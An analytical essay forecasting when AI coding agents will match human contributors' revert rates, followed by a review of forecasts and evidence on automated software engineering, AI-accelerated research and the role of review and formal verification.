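The forecaster lists a few possible sizes for the starting gap and weights each one using evidence about merged code, then does the same for the speed at which the gap closes, using the capability trends. For every combination of size and speed, the forecaster works out how likely agents are to pass the test in each half-year. The forecaster then averages these probabilities using the weights and reserves some probability for whatever the calculation leaves out. Averaging the probabilities works better than averaging the dates, because in some combinations agents never pass.

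The calculation assumes that maintainers revert 1.5% of regular contributors' changes, near the top of the census's range, and it weights three possible starting gaps between that rate and the rate for agents' changes. A gap of zero gets 40%, because the census found lower revert rates than people's for two of three agents, and the software company that doubled its output saw no clear rise in faults. A gap of 0.3 percentage points gets 35%, as a compromise between those results and less favourable ones. A gap of 0.75 points, which means that agents' changes are reverted 50% more often, gets 25%. It matches the roughly 50% excess of bug fixes in the two closest comparisons within projects, but it doesn't get more weight because developers often repair agents' code without reverting it, and because agents have improved since those comparisons. Several of these studies cover the same agents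 and months, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The CVE counts get no weight, since they are consistent with almost any gap.

This forecast gives a 25% weight to the reliability gap halving every six months, the rate implied by METR's time horizon. It gives 45% to the gap halving every 18 months, because METR's maintainer study suggested that agents improve more slowly where judgement matters. The remaining 30% goes to the gap never closing, which could happen if projects cut back on review or gave agents harder work as fast as agents improved.

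**The chance of passing.** With 15,000 changes in each group, the standard error of the difference between the revert rates is 0.14 points. Allowing for the similarity assumed earlier between changes in the same project raises it to 0.17. Agents then pass when the measured gap is below 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.17, or about 0.22 points. In a given half-year, they have a 90% chance of passing if the true gap is zero, a 31% chance if it is 0.3 points, and almost none if it is 0.75. The calculation treats results from different half-years as independent once the true gap is known.

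The table gives the probability that the first qualifying half-year has arrived by each date, after averaging over the three paces.

| Gap in early 2027 | Weight | First half of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 points | 35% | 14% | 33% | 63% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.75 points | 25% | 0% | 3% | 21% | 57% | 70% |
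| Weighted average | | 37% | 48% | 67% | 84% | 90% |
| After the reserve | | 33% | 43% | 60% | 75% | 81% |

The last row multiplies the average by 0.9 and adds the remaining 10 percentage points to "2035 or later", which brings it to 19%. Those points cover the chance that no qualifying result is possible, for example because developers remove agents' signatures and too few identifiable agent changes remain to match with human ones.

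The median is the first half of 2028. The middle half of the distribution runs from the first half of 2027, the earliest possible answer, to the end of 2030. The first half of 2027 is also the most likely answer, at 33%.

These probabilities depend heavily on judgement. A sceptic who gave the three starting gaps weights of 20%, 35% and 45% would estimate a 46% chance of a date by the end of 2028, instead of 60%, and a median date in the first half of 2029. The margin matters about as much. With a margin of 0.25 points and 40,000 changes in each group, the original weights give a 41% chance by the end of 2028 and 59% by the end of 2030.

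The median date is also early partly because the question counts code after it has been reviewed and merged, and counts AI-written code as human when it isn't labeled. Both narrow the measured gap between AI and human code.

The starting gap is the easiest input to improve. The resolver's code could run on pull requests merged in the second half of 2026 once their 90-day windows have all ended, in spring 2027. That would replace three guessed gaps with a measured one more than a year before the question can resolve.

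## What the trends imply for automated software engineering

Under the forecast above, agents have a 60% chance of matching regular contributors on reverts by the end of 2028. Many people who follow such forecasts care about a different event, when a company could build and maintain software with few or no engineers. That could happen before parity or long after it, depending on how well the rest of the process handles faulty changes. Forecasters have defined several milestones for it, none of which includes a failure rate.

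### Milestones and their current dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts three milestones. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

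An AI could qualify as an Automated Coder and still break things more often per change than a company's engineers did, if it makes far more changes and repairs most of the damage. Agents could also match people's revert rate on reviewed bug fixes and still need someone to decide what to build.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved by a similar amount. Those dates relied on METR's time horizon, and nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version of their method, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

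months until an Automated Coder = *T* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Here *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and *T* is the number of months in which *u* − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *T* at five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April. Starting from that figure, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, the formula gives early 2027. Disagreement about how much AI helps engineers now can therefore shift the date by more than three years.

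On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In their model the Automated Coder arrives first, so the new forecast implies that one will exist by the end of 2027.

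METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, did most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland's group put the part due to AI at a 1.7-fold speed-up, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance by November. Extrapolating from engineers' own reports of their uplift gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement among the group's extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. The group also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors.

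METR's own staff have produced a slower forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model by Thomas Kwa with eight parameters, where the AI Futures Project's has 33. Kwa had found that a single assumption about the time horizon could move the larger model's Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so the simpler one leaves the time horizon out. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is

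*f* = 1 / [1 + (*E* / *CS*)^*v*]

where *C* is the available compute, *S* is how efficiently software uses it, and *E* is the value of *C* × *S* at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent *v* sets how quickly extra capability turns into extra automation. People do the remaining tasks, and those hold up everything else, so human labour goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as far. That is a twofold speed-up at 50% automation and a hundredfold one at 99%.

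Kwa put *f* at 25% to 50% in January 2026, when *C* × *S* was growing about 13-fold a year (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from compute). With *v* at one third, near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% requires a millionfold increase, which would take 5.4 years at that pace. Starting from 25% would take 6.7 years. *f* would therefore reach 99% in roughly 2031 or 2032. The full model, in which automation also speeds up software progress and compute grows more slowly after 2029, has a median of 2032. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date, and the model predates the November evidence. It also treats software engineering and research judgement as one skill.

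| Milestone | Forecaster | Published | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely during 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
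| 99% of AI research tasks automated | Kwa | February 2026 | Median 2032 |

These milestones all concern AI companies, and none of the forecasters claims that agents will be maintaining pytest by those dates. Whether agents could do so depends on how much the reliability of each change matters, and people who follow the field hold three different views on this.

### The case that errors compound

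On one view, reliability is the bottleneck because software is built through long series of changes. If each of 100 independent changes has a 99% chance of being sound, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are. At 99.9% each, the chance is 90%. An agent that succeeds on almost every task can therefore fail on most large projects, and the results for the chains of 20 requests described earlier were close to what this calculation predicts. On a related point, Halstead thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will hold back the Automated Coder, and that the uplift trend would slow if these lag behind technical skill and skill can't make up for them.

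The arithmetic applies to people as well. If maintainers revert 1.5% of human changes, 100 human changes in a row all survive only 22% of the time, yet open-source projects last for decades because somebody finds the faults and repairs them. The more useful quantity is the number of undiscovered faults in the software at any time. Suppose a project merges *c* changes a month, a share *p* of them are faulty, and each remaining fault has a chance *g* of being found and fixed in a given month. The number of faults then settles at

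live faults = *c* × *p* / *g*

A project that makes 100 changes a month, 1% of them faulty, and has a 10% monthly chance of finding each fault carries about ten faults at a time. If agents raise its output tenfold at the same failure rate, that number rises to 100. Unless the project also finds faults faster, keeping the number at ten would require a failure rate of 0.1%. Matching the human failure rate per change is therefore not enough for a project that wants much more output. The company that doubled its developers' output saw no rise in the share of changes it reverted, but a constant share would still double the number of live faults.

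Data on software releases are consistent with something other than writing code now limiting output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads also did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, then by Amdahl's law, the rule behind Kwa's 1 / (1 − *f*), a 30% rise in releases implies that coding had been about 36% of the work behind each release. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

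Obstacles other than reliability could also explain that result. The other 64% of the work includes deciding what to build, talking to users and reviewing changes, and faultless agents would speed up only the part spent finding and repairing faults. Some of the extra coding activity may also be longer code for the same function, in which case coding sped up by less than 2.8 times and made up more than 36% of the work. The flat downloads suggest another limit, since people have only so much use for new software.

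Google DeepMind's experience is similar. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The 88% includes changes for which a person wrote only one sentence of instructions, so it is not an error rate. It does show that people were still involved in most changes, although the company had every reason to remove them. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, has since told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (2026). Either the situation changed within weeks, or the two statements use different standards for what counts as a speed-up.

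### The case that checking is cheap

The opposing view is that agents' mistakes don't matter much, because a company can run tests, have other agents review each change, discard failures and try again, all at a falling cost. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead allow for this when they set the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 instead of the 32 that their full model gives, partly because AI can complete coding tasks in less efficient ways than people would.

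Several layers of checking can catch far more faults than one. If 5% of an agent's changes are faulty, tests catch 80% of the faults and a reviewing agent catches 70% of the rest, only 0.3% of the changes reach users with a fault. But this assumes that the layers miss faults independently. If neither the tests nor the reviewer can recognise one fault in ten, such as a plugin's dependence on undocumented behaviour, and they catch the others at the same rates as before, the figure rises to about 0.8%. Extra layers of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.5%. Agents that write both the code and its tests probably have many such shared blind spots.

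The usefulness of retries depends on the accuracy of the check that decides when to stop. If an agent gets a difficult change right 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones, about 51% of accepted attempts are correct. More retries raise the chance of getting an accepted change, but not the chance that it is correct. If the check never accepts a wrong attempt, every accepted change is correct, however unreliable the agent is.

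Formal verification comes close to such a check. An engineer states a property of the program precisely, a person or a machine writes a proof that the program has it, and a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The method has taken too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs that stood in the way.

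The proofs establish only the stated properties. For one RISC-V library, they show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a much stronger guarantee than tests give, because it covers every such input, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, multi-threaded programs, or whether the library computes the right answer. A proof would have caught the fault in pytest's one-line fix only if someone had written down beforehand that clean-up must happen in the order pytest-xdist expected. Nobody had, so the hard part, identifying that requirement, would have remained.

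Large rewrites are the other main evidence for this view. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read closely, so the project had to depend on automatic checks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

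Both projects show that agents can produce very large amounts of working code when the goal is clear. But rewrites suit agents unusually well, because the old program already defines the right behaviour in most situations, and engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors before the program runs. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against. The rewrites are therefore good evidence that checking can make up for unreliable agents where a specification exists, but weak evidence about ordinary work in a maintained project, where maintainers often work out the specification during review.

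### The case that maintained projects come last

Some of the disagreement disappears if development of different kinds of software is automated at different times. On this view, established open-source projects are among the hardest to automate, because they have many users who depend on unplanned behaviour and volunteer maintainers with little time for review. Research code inside an AI company often has one user, who reads the result the same day and then throws the code away.

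In the review example from the first section, if a fault wastes 100 hours, review is worthwhile when at least 1% of changes are faulty. If a fault wastes only one hour, the threshold is 100%, so review never saves time. In research, a subtle bug in an experiment can also produce a false result that misdirects months of later work, but most failed experiments waste little time.

The only randomised evidence on speed from maintained projects now shows modest gains. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported on its follow-up, the experiment whose participants had been reluctant to work without AI. It covered 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first study finished tasks 18% faster with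 AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

Both intervals include zero effect, but the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. The withheld tasks described earlier probably lowered them, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more of the keenest AI users from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made the time for each task hard to record. Some also said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, which a measure of speed does not capture. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the data as suggesting "material acceleration", while the original update calls them very weak evidence for the size of the speedup, a more cautious description that fits the numbers better.

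The evidence from inside AI companies is more dramatic but harder to check. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models, and outsiders can't check the parts of METR's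 evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of overall progress would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and compute growth did not double, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more, perhaps two- to threefold. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

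Each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. If progress sped up only 1.4-fold, the same reasoning gives a labour speed-up of about threefold before allowing for exhausted ideas. The staff reports may not be independent support either, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Developers in METR's first study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Output inside these companies has grown. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much and does as much as it used to, which is doubtful because agents' changes tend to be much longer than humans'. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's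 modelling.

Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each of 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The three models' estimates for a typical pull request differed by a factor of 2.5. The hours are an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less. Codex is open source, but a well-funded AI company runs it, so its development resembles Anthropic's more than pytest's.

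These findings support the idea that AI research is being automated ahead of volunteer-run projects, with two reservations. First, the METR trial ended before the strongest 2026 models arrived, so part of the contrast between maintainers and AI companies may reflect the date. Second, work outside open source isn't always easier for AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Newer models also fell short in Hong's November test, described earlier. Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, but like maintained projects, they require unwritten context.

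### Observations that would separate the views

If reliability is the bottleneck, we would expect releases to start keeping pace with coding activity only where agents' failure rates have fallen. We would also expect companies to keep having people steer most changes until agents can finish long chains of requests unaided. It would be good evidence for this view if the best agent's share of flawless 20-request chains rose from 56% to 90%, and the share of changes that people steer at Google DeepMind soon fell sharply from 88%. If the Google DeepMind share fell first, while agents still often failed to complete such chains, that would count against this view.

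If checking code is easy, companies will probably remove people from the process while agents' raw error rates are still above human ones. The experiment proposed earlier, in which a project chooses at random which agent changes a person reviews, would test this directly. If the unreviewed changes needed no more repairs than the reviewed ones over the following year, human review was adding little. Another test is whether Claude can keep the proofs for the 123 verified libraries valid through a year of ordinary commits, since each proof holds for only one version of the code. It also matters whether Claude can extend those proofs from memory safety to correct results. Researchers could also compare the record of bug fixes in Bun's new Rust code with that of the old version at the same age.

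The best way to test the view that maintained projects will be automated last is to measure AI's effect on them and on AI companies' own code in the same months. METR could repeat its speed trial with the agents of late 2026, perhaps paying more so that fewer developers refuse to take part. Epoch AI could estimate unassisted hours for projects such as pytest and scikit-learn as well as for Codex. If AI made experienced volunteers 20% to 30% faster but engineers at AI companies several times faster, an Automated Coder could arrive years before agents can run an established project. Similar gains in both settings would mean that the difficulty of maintained code has been overstated and that the dates forecast for AI companies are a fair guide to other software projects.

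Growth in merged pull requests or lines of code would not help to choose between the views, because all three predict it.
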